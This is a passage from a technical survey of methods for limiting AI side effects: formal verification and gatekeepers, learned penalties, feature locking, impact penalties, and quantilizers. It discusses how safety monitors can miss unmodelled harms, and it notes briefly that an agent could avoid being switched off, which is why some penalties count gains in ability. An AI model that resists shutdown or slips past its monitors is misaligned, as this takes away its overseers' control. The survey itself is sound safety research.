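The world model can be incomplete and uncertain. Where nobody can predict what a person will do, it can include a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier has to show that the system is safe for each of them. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a plan verified as safe for $n$ steps is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$, this bound is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000.

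The design also addresses the damage from optimizing too hard. Dalrymple and colleagues require specifications that can, at least in theory, be satisfied completely. Once a system has met its specification, it gains nothing by optimizing the same measure further, unlike the agents in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. Because the specification is explicit, regulators and members of the public can also read it and object.

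Under their definition, the world model should include all potential future effects "relevant to the safety specification", and over-approximate them if feasible. A specification for the coffee robot that mentions only collisions would therefore permit a world model that leaves out the floor. Dearden and Boutilier's backward search from the reward table has the same weakness. In both cases, an omission from the specification or reward table carries over into the model.

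### The critics and the reply

Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says the approach has only moved the problem of safety "around a bit", because somebody still has to show that the world model matches reality. He would rather researchers spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. Andrew Dickson is equally sceptical in his essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by a supporter, quotes Dickson's view that any proof will concern only "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world.

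The reply concedes that the guarantees are about a model, but argues that a useful model can be vague as long as it is correct. For example, a claim that a temperature stays below 50 degrees can be true without giving the temperature. Dickson had argued that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating a whole human body. According to the reply, an engineer could instead compare each protein of a virus with each protein on the surface of a human cell, to check whether any could help the virus enter. Because this check is an over-approximation, it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

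This answers the complaint about detail better than the complaint about omissions. The check covers only infection, but Dalrymple and colleagues' specification for DNA synthesis also covers toxic chemicals. An engineer who thought only of infection could have a perfect proof and still approve a sequence for making a toxin.

The supporters' best answer on specifications is that they don't have to list everything people value, because they can instead define a region of states that the system must not leave. A rule that keeps a robot on a rubber mat also protects the carpet, the rug and the dog beyond the mat without mentioning them, provided the robot can only cause harm where it is. The rule doesn't protect anything on the mat, though, and a robot that has to fetch coffee from across the street needs a large permitted region, which leaves more things unprotected.

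Another safeguard is a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and hands control to a simpler backup system if they disagree. The monitor can catch errors only in things the model predicts and the sensors measure. If the model leaves out the carpet, coffee on the carpet doesn't contradict any of its predictions, so the monitor doesn't detect the stain.

Both sides agree on more than the titles suggest. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that Goodhart's law applies to proxies for harm too, so a specification may have to be very accurate. They argue that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world and that theirs at least writes them down. In reply, the supporter says that the approach suits power grids and supply chains but probably not chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do.

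### From gatekeepers to verified software

The largest test of these ideas so far is a £59 million programme that the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began in 2024. It aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful systems should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies their outputs.

The programme has since cancelled a plan to fund specialized machine learning. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought many of the abilities he wanted would soon arrive anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million to tools for writing and checking proofs.

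The revised plan of May 2026 is less ambitious than the original. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and that the programme will focus on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. She also accepts much of the critics' diagnosis. As AI systems take over finding proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them. The programme therefore funds tools that help people find hidden assumptions and missing cases, and research on how the people affected can help decide what a specification should contain.

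Software is a sensible place to start, because verified code is much closer to what runs than a 64-state model is to an office. But a proof about code can still leave out the hardware or an attack that nobody considered. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a call for proposals, opened on 4 September 2026, that asks for machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". A separate team will then attack each verified system, which could reveal what the proofs left out before the software is used.

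## Learning the missing penalties from people

A proof can only cover harms that somebody has written into the specification. Saisubramanian and colleagues assume that designers will miss some. But people around a robot can see what it damages and tell it. The robot then learns the missing penalties after deployment, without changing the original model of the task.

### The task first, the penalty second

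The robot first collects feedback on which of its actions have side effects. It then fits a penalty function to this feedback, and the function also predicts penalties for situations nobody has commented on. Finally, it plans again, putting the task first and the penalty second. Among the plans whose task score is within a slack $\delta$ of the best possible, it picks the one with the lowest penalty.

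One reason to keep the objectives separate is that they may be measured in different units, such as minutes for pushing a box and dollars for cleaning a rug. A weighted sum would need an exchange rate between minutes and dollars, whereas a user can probably say how much extra time the job is allowed to take.

Suppose a robot can push a box across a room by any of three routes. Each move takes one unit of time, and the robot has learned a penalty of 10 for each square of rug it crosses.

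| Route | Moves | Rug squares | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across | 10 | 3 | 30 |
| Over the edge of the rug | 12 | 1 | 10 |
| All the way round | 14 | 0 | 0 |

With no slack, the robot goes straight across the rug. With a slack of 2 or 3 moves it crosses the edge, and with 4 or more it goes around. To find the smallest slack that avoids the damage, the method removes every action with a side effect and solves the task again. Here the best time rises from 10 moves to 14, so the smallest slack is 4. If the task can't be done without those actions, the user has to choose a slack.

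The strict order makes the robot insensitive to how bad the damage is. If the user allows only three extra moves, the robot crosses one square of rug whether the penalty is 10 or 10,000. A robot that added penalties to moves would go all the way round once the penalty per square exceeded 2. The strict order can also make the robot take a long detour to avoid trivial damage. With a slack of 4 and a penalty of 0.01 per square, it makes four extra moves to reduce the total penalty by 0.03. Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge that their planner uses up the slack even when the improvement is minimal.

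### What different kinds of feedback teach

The experiments compare several ways of collecting feedback, each of which leaves out something different.

| Feedback | What the person does | What the robot does not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Exact penalties | States the penalty for randomly chosen actions | Nothing is missing, but people may find exact numbers hard to give |
| Strict approval | Rejects every action with a side effect | How severe the effect is |
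| Lenient approval | Rejects only actions with severe effects | That mild effects exist |
| Corrections | Watches, interrupts and names a better action | Whether other actions would also have been acceptable |
| Demonstrations | Does the whole task a few times | Anything about situations that the demonstrations never reach |

The robot can also explore in a simulator that reports penalties. In all cases, random forest regression, a standard statistical method, generalizes from the data.

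Saisubramanian and colleagues tested these options on box pushing and on driving past puddles, using five layouts of each problem on 15-by-15 grids. Severe effects had a penalty of 10 and mild ones 5, and the results are averages over 100 trials. Where the robot could avoid all damage, corrections needed few samples. Exact penalties and strict approval also greatly reduced the damage with 500 queries. Lenient approval did less well because it gave the robot no information about mild effects. Demonstrations were better than no feedback, but adding more did not always help. They contain few examples of what to avoid, and the person's route may take longer than the slack allows.

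The ranking changed when every route to the goal crossed a harmful surface. For these cases, the slack was set at 15% of the expected cost of the task, because the avoidable cases had usually needed no more than that. Strict approval now did worse, because the robot had to choose the lesser damage and this feedback does not distinguish mild damage from severe damage. Demonstrations did about as well as the other methods.

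These results show that the penalties can be learned under favourable conditions. An oracle took the place of the human, and the paper leaves mistakes in human feedback to future work. Five hundred queries are also a lot for a person to answer for a box-moving task.

### What the slack guarantees

Saisubramanian and colleagues compare their approach with seven earlier ones in a table. Only theirs has a tick for bounded guarantees, and the column heading limits these to the agent's task. The guarantee is that

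$$V^*(s_0) - V^{\pi}(s_0) \le \delta$$

where $s_0$ is the starting state and both values refer to the stated objective. This is a value-loss bound, except that the user chooses its size and the robot deliberately spends the permitted loss on avoiding damage. The table has no column for a guarantee about harm.

One can derive a limited guarantee of that kind. Suppose the learned penalty is wrong by at most $e$ at each step. The predicted damage of any policy is then wrong by at most $e/(1-\gamma)$. If the planner picks the policy with the least predicted damage within the slack, the actual damage exceeds the least possible within the slack by at most

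$$\frac{2e}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.95$ this is $40e$. If the robot mistakes one kind of rug for bare floor, $e$ is 10 and the cap is 400, but a penalty of 10 at every step forever adds up to only 200. The cap is useful only if somebody knows that the penalty function is accurate everywhere, including on surfaces nobody has commented on. Even then, the least harmful policy within the slack may do a lot of damage.

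The published formula can also rule out a detour that the total slack is large enough to allow. It lets the planner take an action only if that action is at most $(1-\gamma)\delta$ worse for the task than the best action in that state. Losing this much at every step adds up to $\delta$, so the guarantee holds. But a detour usually loses a lot at one or two decisions and nothing afterwards. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the four extra moves around the rug have a total discounted loss of about 2.2. If the slack is set to that amount, the formula allows a loss of 0.11 per decision. The first step off the straight route already loses about 1.2, so the robot would push the box straight across the rug. In the experiments, slack did reduce the damage, so the planner there presumably applied the limit less strictly.

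The paper lists several conditions. The robot's state must contain the features on which the damage depends. The effects must appear immediately, and the same action in the same state must always cause them. They must not be catastrophic or prevent the robot from completing its task. According to the paper, safety-critical effects may require changing the order of the objectives so that avoiding harm comes before the task. Learning from the damage itself is a poor option when even one accident is unacceptable.

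### Harms that build up over a journey

A passenger may tolerate one splash but not a car that drives fast through every puddle. No single action is to blame, so a separate penalty for each action cannot capture the complaint. *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers* (Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2023) describes a method in which people or another source label whole journeys by the severity of their side effects. In one example, the side effect is mild if the car spends more than a quarter of the journey driving fast through puddles with no pedestrians nearby.

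The program learns a small finite-state machine from the labelled journeys to summarize the relevant history. The planner combines this machine with the original MDP and solves for the best policy under two kinds of limit. The loss on the task, measured from the start, must stay within the slack, and the expected discounted frequency of each category of harm $c$ must not exceed $\alpha_c$.

The second limit applies to harm directly. If a harm in category $c$ does at most $h_c$ damage, the expected damage is at most $\alpha_c h_c$, which is 1 for $\alpha_c = 0.01$ and $h_c = 100$. If no policy meets both limits, the user has to relax one. By contrast, the strict order of task and penalty still gives the user a plan, though that plan may cause damage.

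However, the planner applies the limit to predicted categories. Srivastava and colleagues call their formulation an approximation because the learned machine may not be fully accurate. Someone also has to supply the high-level features it learns from, such as whether there is a puddle or a pedestrian. The researchers report better results than the earlier penalty method in two simulated problems, using limited past data.

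### Changing the room instead of the robot

If a rug covers the whole floor and a robot has to cross it, feedback can't prevent the damage, but a person could put a protective sheet over the rug. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein call this environment shaping. The robot shows the person sample journeys, and the person estimates the damage from them. If the damage is more than the person will tolerate, they choose the change to the room with the largest reduction in damage minus its cost. The robot then plans again in the changed room, and the process repeats until the damage is tolerable or no change is worth making.

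In one test, Saisubramanian and colleagues gave the simulated person 24 possible changes. The penalty was 0.2 per unit of area for covering a rug, 0.4 for removing it, and 1 for moving a vase, compared with 5 for dirtying the rug or knocking over the vase. After seeing at most five journeys, the person found a change that prevented the damage without altering the robot's route. Learning from feedback failed in this test, partly because the robot's state did not include the surface. In a driving test with potholes, trying all the changes eliminated the damage after ten sample journeys, while considering just four of them only reduced it.

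The algorithm guarantees that the robot can still do its task within the slack and that the estimated damage does not increase, but not that the damage falls to a tolerable level. The paper also defines a stronger condition, robust shaping, under which every policy within the slack causes only tolerable damage. A sheet over the whole rug achieves this, because the box cannot touch the rug on any route. In such a room, a value-loss bound that is within the slack does keep damage to the rug tolerable, even if the planner's model omits the rug. This protection comes from the sheet and extends only to the rug.

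More recently, *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) describes a way for people to correct a robot's learned reward by moving things in the scene. Earlier methods of this kind learned only from people pushing the robot, which this method also allows. It is designed for learning rewards in general and does not focus on side effects, but someone who moves a vase out of the way could both protect it and show the robot that it matters.

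### Keeping uncertain features locked

All these methods let the robot change anything until somebody objects. Zhang, Durfee and Singh reverse this default in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (2018). They sort the features of the world into those the robot may change, those it must leave alone and those it is unsure about. The robot treats the uncertain features as locked until a person gives permission. It computes the best policy that never enters a state in which a locked feature has changed.

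If the robot's model is correct, the guarantee is much stronger than a slack. The robot does no damage to any locked feature, so it does not matter how bad that damage would have been, and nobody has to assign a penalty or even realize that the feature matters. In the earlier classification, this covers features that are in the ground model but not in $R$.

This can force the robot to take a long detour or leave it unable to act. It can ask for permission, but asking about everything would exhaust the user. The program therefore looks for features that could affect the best plan. In one example, a robot has to reach a switch in an office with a carpet, three boxes and three doors. It only needs to ask about the carpet, two boxes and one door, because no best plan changes the third box or the other two doors.

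If the robot may ask only once, about $k$ features, it calculates for each possible question how much more a different question could have improved its plan, given the combination of user wishes that makes this difference largest. It then asks the question for which this shortfall is smallest. In 1,500 simulated rooms with ten carpets each, this method found questions as good as those from exhaustive search in less time. A cruder way of choosing questions would not make the robot less safe, because the robot would still change only what the user has permitted.

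*Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) covers robots that start without a safe plan. The robot asks about one feature at a time, trying to use few questions, until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists. Suppose there are two routes to a switch, one crossing carpets 1 and 2 and the other crossing carpets 1 and 3. The chance that the user permits dirt is 0.5 for carpet 1 and 0.6 for each of the others. Starting with carpet 1 takes 1.7 questions on average, compared with 2.24 when starting with the carpet most likely to be allowed, because a refusal on carpet 1 rules out both routes.

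Strict locks don't work well when accidents are possible. When the coffee robot tries to hand over the coffee, it succeeds eight times in ten and spills it one time in ten. If the floor is a locked feature, the robot may never attempt a handover in the office, and the user gets no coffee. Zhang and colleagues mention that a planner could instead limit how often the robot enters unsafe states. The coffee robot would have to be allowed about one spill for every eight coffees delivered, and the severity of a spill would matter again.

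Locking also conflicts with abstraction. Dearden and Boutilier's program deletes the floor because it does not affect the reward, but a planner can only lock a feature that is in its model. The planner would therefore have to keep every uncertain feature and whatever influences it, which could bring back most of the states that abstraction was supposed to remove. Locking also assumes that the robot knows the complete model, so it cannot protect a floor that is missing from the ground model. It further assumes that the user understands the model's features and that permission to change one feature gives no information about the others.

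### The stated reward as evidence

Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, deals with uncertainty about the reward before anyone gives feedback. Saisubramanian and colleagues explain that the agent treats the stated reward like a set of demonstrations and uses it to infer what the designer intended.

For example, suppose the designer of the coffee robot considered only bare floors. A reward table without carpets produces good behaviour on bare floors whether the true penalty for staining a carpet is zero or 100 per step, so the table gives the robot no evidence about which penalty is right. If the robot plans cautiously, judging each plan by the worst of the plausible rewards, it avoids the unfamiliar carpet.

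This reasoning can fail if the carpet was there all along and the designer simply overlooked it. A robot following the stated reward then crosses the carpet in the same office the reward was written for, and an agent that treats this as a demonstration will conclude that carpets are unimportant. The method is therefore more a way to make agents cautious in new surroundings than a way to protect everything the designer forgot. Saisubramanian and colleagues' table lists the method as having no bounded guarantee even for the task. They add that its inventors acknowledged that the algorithm does not scale to large, complex settings, and that a deployed system with a new reward function needs extensive testing.

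### Updating the objective as the world changes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model predicts severe damage when a robot's objective is incomplete and never changes. They also examine a case in which a person sees the state of the world at regular intervals and each time either gives the robot a new objective or switches it off.

Without further assumptions, the robot could raise a rewarded attribute by a tiny amount between two interventions while lowering an omitted one enormously. The person can therefore guarantee no better than zero gain, which they get by switching the robot off immediately (Proposition 3).

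Theorem 3 assumes an efficient robot, which lowers an omitted attribute only when this frees resources for the rewarded ones. This rules out pointless damage, such as a coffee robot tracking mud into the office after the user already has coffee. If the person rewards the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning those that add the most utility per unit of the shared resource, then there is a region around the current state in which every gain on the stated objective also raises utility. If the robot changes the world slowly enough to stay inside that region until the next intervention, the person can then choose the rewarded attributes again in the same way, and utility keeps rising (Proposition 4).

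The content recommender shows why the timing matters. An attribute's sensitivity there is one divided by twice its level, so the designers are right to reward revenue and engagement at first, while both are low. Suppose these two rise together while the other two fall together:

| Revenue and engagement | Diversity and well-being | Total utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 19.5 |
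| 7 | 1 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 |

A person who intervenes at 5 gets the best possible result. At 7, the whole gain is gone, and the last 1% of extra revenue and engagement lowers the result by another 1.9. Some damage is also too sudden for this scheme. The coffee robot ruins the floor in a single step, so the person would have to intervene before that step.

If the robot can also hold all unrewarded attributes constant, the process converges to the best state (Proposition 5). The person rewards only the most and the least sensitive attribute in each round. In the recommender, rewarding revenue and diversity in one round could move both to 5. Rewarding engagement and well-being in a second round would do the same for them, bringing utility to 20. But to set up the second round, the person has to know the current level of community well-being and how much it is worth, and the designers left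 well-being out partly because it is hard to measure.

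## Penalizing change whatever it means

People can only teach a robot about damage they notice. Another approach is to have the robot change as little as possible while it does its task, in the hope that it will also spare things nobody has listed.

### If every omitted attribute stays the same

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell work out the ideal case in their model of attributes that compete for a resource. Let $s_J$ be the rewarded attributes, $s_K$ the omitted ones, and $s_K^{(0)}$ the levels at which the omitted ones start. The stated objective is the person's own utility with the omitted attributes fixed at those levels:

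$$\tilde U(s_J) = U(s_J, s_K^{(0)})$$

If the robot never changes an omitted attribute, its score on this objective always equals the full evaluation (Proposition 2). The proof takes two lines:

1. Every state the robot reaches has the form $(s_J, s_K^{(0)})$.
2. The person's utility there is $U(s_J, s_K^{(0)})$, which is $\tilde U(s_J)$ by definition.

Every gain on the stated objective is then an equal gain for the person, however hard the robot optimizes, and no one needs to know how bad the avoided damage would have been.

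This requires the designer to weigh the rewarded attributes correctly, given the current levels of the others. It also requires a robot that can hold every omitted attribute constant, including those nobody has thought of. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this fundamentally difficult for "a presumably large and unknown set of attributes".

The proposition also doesn't guarantee any gain. In the content recommender, diversity and well-being start at 7 each and use up 98 of the 100 units of the shared resource. If they stay there, revenue and engagement share the other 2 units, and their starting levels of 1 each are already the best split, so total utility stays at 16. Freezing the omitted attributes prevents the fall to 14.1 but also rules out the rise to 20.

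### Counting the states a robot can no longer reach

A practical method needs a measure of change that works without a list of attributes. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure how many situations an agent has put out of its own reach. The reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ is

$$\mathrm{Reach}(x,y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N}\right]$$

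where $N$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$. If the discount factor $\gamma_r$ is 1, this is simply the best achievable chance of ever getting there. The penalty compares the agent's state $s$ with a baseline state $s'$, averaging over all states in the model:

$$d(s;s') = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{y}\max\left(\mathrm{Reach}(s',y)-\mathrm{Reach}(s,y),\,0\right)$$

The agent then maximizes its reward minus a weight $\lambda$ times this penalty.

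In the version that worked best, the baseline is the state the agent would be in if it had done nothing on its last step. When the baseline was the starting state, an agent in a simulated sushi restaurant took a dish off the conveyor belt so that the customer couldn't eat it. Using inaction as the baseline also has a problem. A driverless car that does nothing on a winding road will crash, so it would incur no penalty for spilling coffee inside the car.

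The main test took place on a small grid where a box blocks the agent's way to a goal. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box down into a corner and can never get it out. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes the box to the right. It can push the box back, but it then ends up on the other side of the box, so it can't restore the original state exactly. A cruder penalty, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline state, is therefore at its maximum for both routes. The relative reachability penalty is higher for the corner route, because the agent can no longer reach any state with the box elsewhere.

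The goal was worth 50 points and each move cost 1. Krakovna and colleagues scored the safe route as 1 and the corner as 0, and averaged over 20 runs. Agents with the relative reachability penalty scored close to 1, while agents with no penalty or the cruder one scored 0. However, the researchers tried eight weights for each penalty and kept the one with the best average score on the designer's true preferences, and a designer who hasn't thought of the box wouldn't have that score to tune with.

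The formula treats all states alike, including the ones nobody wants. Suppose the coffee robot is at the shop with muddy wheels, and its model consists of its location, the state of its wheels and the state of the floor. The robot can reach seven of the eight combinations, since it can't be in the office with muddy wheels and an intact floor.

| What the robot does | States it can still reach | Penalty |
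|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 | 0 |
| Drives in with muddy wheels | 4 | 3/8 |
| Wipes its wheels, which can get muddy again | 7 | 0 |
| Wipes its wheels, which then stay clean | 2 | 5/8 |

In the last row, which matches the original example, wiping carries a larger penalty than ruining the floor. A robot with permanently clean wheels can never ruin the floor, and the formula counts this as a loss of options. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states by how much people value being able to reach them, perhaps using human feedback, but somebody would still have to rank the states.

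The penalty also grows much more slowly than the damage. If a room contains ten vases, breaking one makes half of all states unreachable and breaking all ten makes 99.9% unreachable, so ten times the damage roughly doubles the penalty.

### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalize this measure from reaching states to pursuing goals. Their method is called attainable utility preservation. The designer supplies $N$ auxiliary reward functions, which need not include the correct one. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the best discounted total that the agent could still earn on the $i$-th of them after taking action $a$, and let $\varnothing$ stand for doing nothing. In the simpler version from a later paper, the agent maximizes

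$$R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\,Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\,\right|$$

The idea is that breaking an expensive machine interferes with many goals, probably including the one the designer should have written down. The formula penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. Otherwise an agent could avoid being switched off without penalty, since staying on makes it better able to pursue almost any goal.

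Suppose the coffee robot has two auxiliary goals, one worth 1 for every step with an intact floor and the other worth 1 for every step the robot spends at the shop. Trying to drive into the office with muddy wheels lowers the attainable value of the first goal by 17.1. It lowers that of the second by only 0.9, because the robot can drive back to the shop. Wiping the wheels changes neither value. The average change from driving in is 9.0, so with $\lambda = 0.1$ the penalty is about 0.9. This is more than the 0.70 that the robot gains by not wiping, so it wipes its wheels.

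Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, prove that easily reversible actions incur only small penalties. If an agent can get from either of two states to the other within $k$ steps, the attainable value of any reward function between 0 and 1 differs between them by at most

$$\frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.95$, this limit is 1 for $k = 1$ and 8.0 for $k = 10$, compared with a maximum of 20 for changes that the agent cannot undo. It applies even to an objective that nobody has written down, provided the objective is a function of the model's states. Like the earlier caps, the limit grows with the range of the rewards, to about 800 for $k = 10$ if the worst state is 100 times as bad.

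The paper's experiments use SafeLife, a game in which patterns of living cells grow and die according to their neighbours. The agent earns rewards for building or removing certain cells. Green cells don't affect the reward, and disturbing them counts as a side effect. The researchers let the agent move at random, trained a neural network to compress its observations into a single number, and used that number as the auxiliary reward. The table compares agents trained with and without the penalty, using the same learning algorithm.

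| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Building, easy version | 27.8% | Higher |
| Building while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Building among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Removing cells | About 75% | About the same |

The researchers tested the agents in the environments they had trained in. Agents given a simple penalty for every cell that differed from the start did less damage in the last two tasks. But they earned less reward in all four, and usually earned none where new cells appeared at random.

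### Protecting what others can do

Both measures depend on what the agent itself can do. A driverless car that splashes a pedestrian can still do everything it could do before, so both measures may miss the splash.

Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, define negative side effects by what they do to other agents. They work in symbolic planning, where a state is a list of true and false statements and a plan is a sequence of actions that makes the goal true. Their planners can minimize any of three quantities:

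- the number of statements whose truth changes
- the number of goals that other agents can no longer reach, from a given list of agents and possible goals
- the number of goals that other agents no longer reach if they keep to particular policies.

Each becomes a cost in an ordinary planning problem, which existing planners can solve.

One of their examples is a robot truck driving to a factory. It leaks oil on every square it touches, and animals can no longer enter those squares. Suppose the truck has to cross a three-by-three grid from the top left to the bottom right, and a moose in the bottom left wants to reach the centre. The truck can drive through the centre or along the top and right edges. Both routes contaminate five squares, so a penalty that counts changes is the same for both. A penalty that counts lost goals is lower for the edge route, because only that route leaves the moose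 a way to the centre.

The designer no longer has to list kinds of damage, but must list the agents and what they might want. If the moose isn't on the list, the planner may drive through the centre. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others*, apply the idea to reinforcement learning by adding a reward that depends on how well others can expect to do in future. Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023), in *Epistemic Side Effects*, point out that an agent can also damage what people know, for example by rearranging the kitchen cupboards so that people can't find things. They report that an existing method for physical effects can be extended to such cases only some of the time.

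### Why a ruined floor can count as no change

All these penalties depend only on the states in a model. The coffee robot's eight-state model leaves out the wheels and the floor, so a robot that drives in with muddy wheels arrives in the same abstract state as one that wiped them first. Each state is then as reachable for one robot as for the other, and each auxiliary goal has the same attainable value. The ruined floor adds zero to the penalty, and the damage is still $18.9h$.

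Raising $\lambda$ doesn't help, because the penalty it multiplies is zero. Adding more random auxiliary goals doesn't help either, because each one still assigns a single number to each of the eight states.

The penalty does apply to delivering the coffee, because after a successful handover the robot can no longer reach any of the four states in which the user has no coffee. Raising the penalty's weight far enough would stop the robot from delivering coffee, but would never give it a reason to wipe its wheels.

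Saisubramanian and colleagues note in their survey of the field that methods based on auxiliary goals and future tasks assume the agent's state representation is good enough to calculate the deviations, and that these methods don't directly apply when that representation doesn't match the environment.

If the ground model includes the floor, the planner can calculate the penalty in that model and add it to the reward before simplifying. The floor then affects the reward, so Dearden and Boutilier's program may keep it. But this requires a lot of computation in the ground model. Relative reachability compares every pair of states, which is about 4.2 million pairs for the 2,048-state problem, and Krakovna and colleagues say the exact measure is not practical beyond small grids. Attainable utility preservation needs the optimal action values for each auxiliary goal, and computing these in the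 ground model takes as much work as solving the planning problem that the abstraction was meant to avoid.

### Can a penalty register effects that nobody named?

Supporters can reply that a model may contain far more than its designer had in mind. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise argue in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022) that models learned from data may describe the world with a large vocabulary. A planner could then detect a side effect before carrying out the plan, even if the user never thought of it, and either avoid it or ask the user about it. They also warn that people who didn't build the model themselves may be more likely to give it incomplete goals.

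The results with random goals support this reply. *Conservative Agency* used small grids and reward functions that gave each state a random reward between 0 and 1. As few as five of these functions were enough to keep the agent from wedging a crate in a corner. Turner and colleagues suggest that the attainable values of different goals are correlated, so an action that ruins one tends to ruin many. In SafeLife, a single learned goal was often enough, although nobody had told the agent that green cells mattered.

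In both cases, though, the agent could observe what it was protecting. The crate's position was part of the state, and the green cells were in the images the network learned from. The experiments show that a penalty can protect features the agent represents but nobody has ranked, but not that it can protect a floor missing from the model.

Even for visible features, the SafeLife results were uneven. When Turner and colleagues replaced the learned goal with a random function of the image, side effects fell by 48% in the task where new cells appear at random, but only slightly in the others. Four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than one, which surprised the researchers because more goals had helped in the small grids. At high penalty weights, the agent stopped moving. They warn that an agent may have distant effects that its auxiliary values do not reflect.

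Later work has not closed these gaps. Schimpf and Fluri, in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, argue that current methods fail to meet three requirements for real-world use. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly looked for side effects of language-model agents when evaluating finished agents. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the auxiliary goals with scores from any set of evaluators and adjust the weight after each observed failure. This can limit how often failures occur only if somebody can recognize them.

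## Staying close to behaviour already trusted

A penalty on change protects only what the agent's model represents. But people often know a way of doing the job that causes little harm, such as the way a careful colleague has fetched the coffee for years. That routine does little harm to the office floor even if the model leaves the floor out. A designer can use such behaviour as a baseline policy and limit how far the agent departs from it.

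### Sampling from the best of the baseline

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the "quantilizer", which ranks the options by the stated objective, as a maximizer does, but then picks one at random from the best fraction $q$ of the baseline's behaviour. With $q = 0.1$ it picks from the best tenth, and with $q = 1$ it imitates the baseline. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an agent whose objective is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. If the baseline is what human traders usually do, few of the options in it will cause a crash.

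Let $D(a)$ be the probability that the baseline chooses option $a$, and $Q(a)$ the probability that the quantilizer does. An option in the best fraction becomes at most $1/q$ times as likely as before, and all other options get probability zero, so $Q(a) \le D(a)/q$. Now let $c(a)$ be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying by $c(a)$ and adding up gives

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)$$

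If the baseline has an average cost of 0.01 and $q = 0.1$, the quantilizer's average cost is at most 0.1. The proof assumes only that $c$ is never negative, so the result holds for harm to the floor or the rug and for any harm nobody has listed.

Suppose the baseline leaves the coffee robot's muddy wheels unwiped on one trip in 1,000. Not wiping saves 0.70 on the stated objective, so these trips could well rank highest. The table shows the result if they do, with $h = 100$ for a ruined floor.

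| Fraction $q$ | Trips with muddy wheels | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.9 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 100 | 19 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10 | 189 |
| 0.001 | all | 1,890 |

The damage is still proportional to $h$, but so is the damage the baseline already does. If the office can tolerate ten times the baseline's damage, it can use $q = 0.1$ without knowing $h$.

No rule with the same guarantee scores higher than a quantilizer. If a rule made some option more than $1/q$ times as likely as the baseline does, and all the hidden cost lay in that option, the expected cost would rise by more than a factor of $1/q$. Within that limit, a rule scores best by giving the top-ranked options as much probability as the limit allows, as a quantilizer does. Subtracting a penalty for unusual options from the reward does not give the same guarantee, because an agent that maximizes the result usually settles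 on one option. If the baseline chooses that option one time in a million, the expected hidden cost can rise a millionfold.

A quantilizer is easy to approximate by drawing several samples from the baseline distribution $D$ and returning the best, as *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes. An option $a$ can be chosen only if it is among the $N$ samples, so its chance of being chosen is at most $N \cdot D(a)$. Expected harm is therefore at most $N$ times that of the baseline.

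### Ten choices or one plan

Suppose the robot applies the rule separately at each of ten steps, with $q = 0.1$. Each application can make an action ten times as likely, so a sequence of ten actions can become $10^{10}$ times as likely. If the robot instead draws complete ten-step plans from the baseline and picks one from the best tenth, a plan can become at most ten times as likely.

The difference matters for harm that depends on a combination of actions. Suppose a motor catches fire if the robot runs it at full speed for ten steps in a row, and the baseline uses full speed one step in ten, independently each time. The baseline starts a fire once in ten billion runs. If full speed always ranks highest, choosing step by step starts a fire on every run, whereas choosing among whole plans does so at most once in a billion. (If the harm at each step depends only on that step's action, the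 expected harms add up and the factor stays at 10 either way.)

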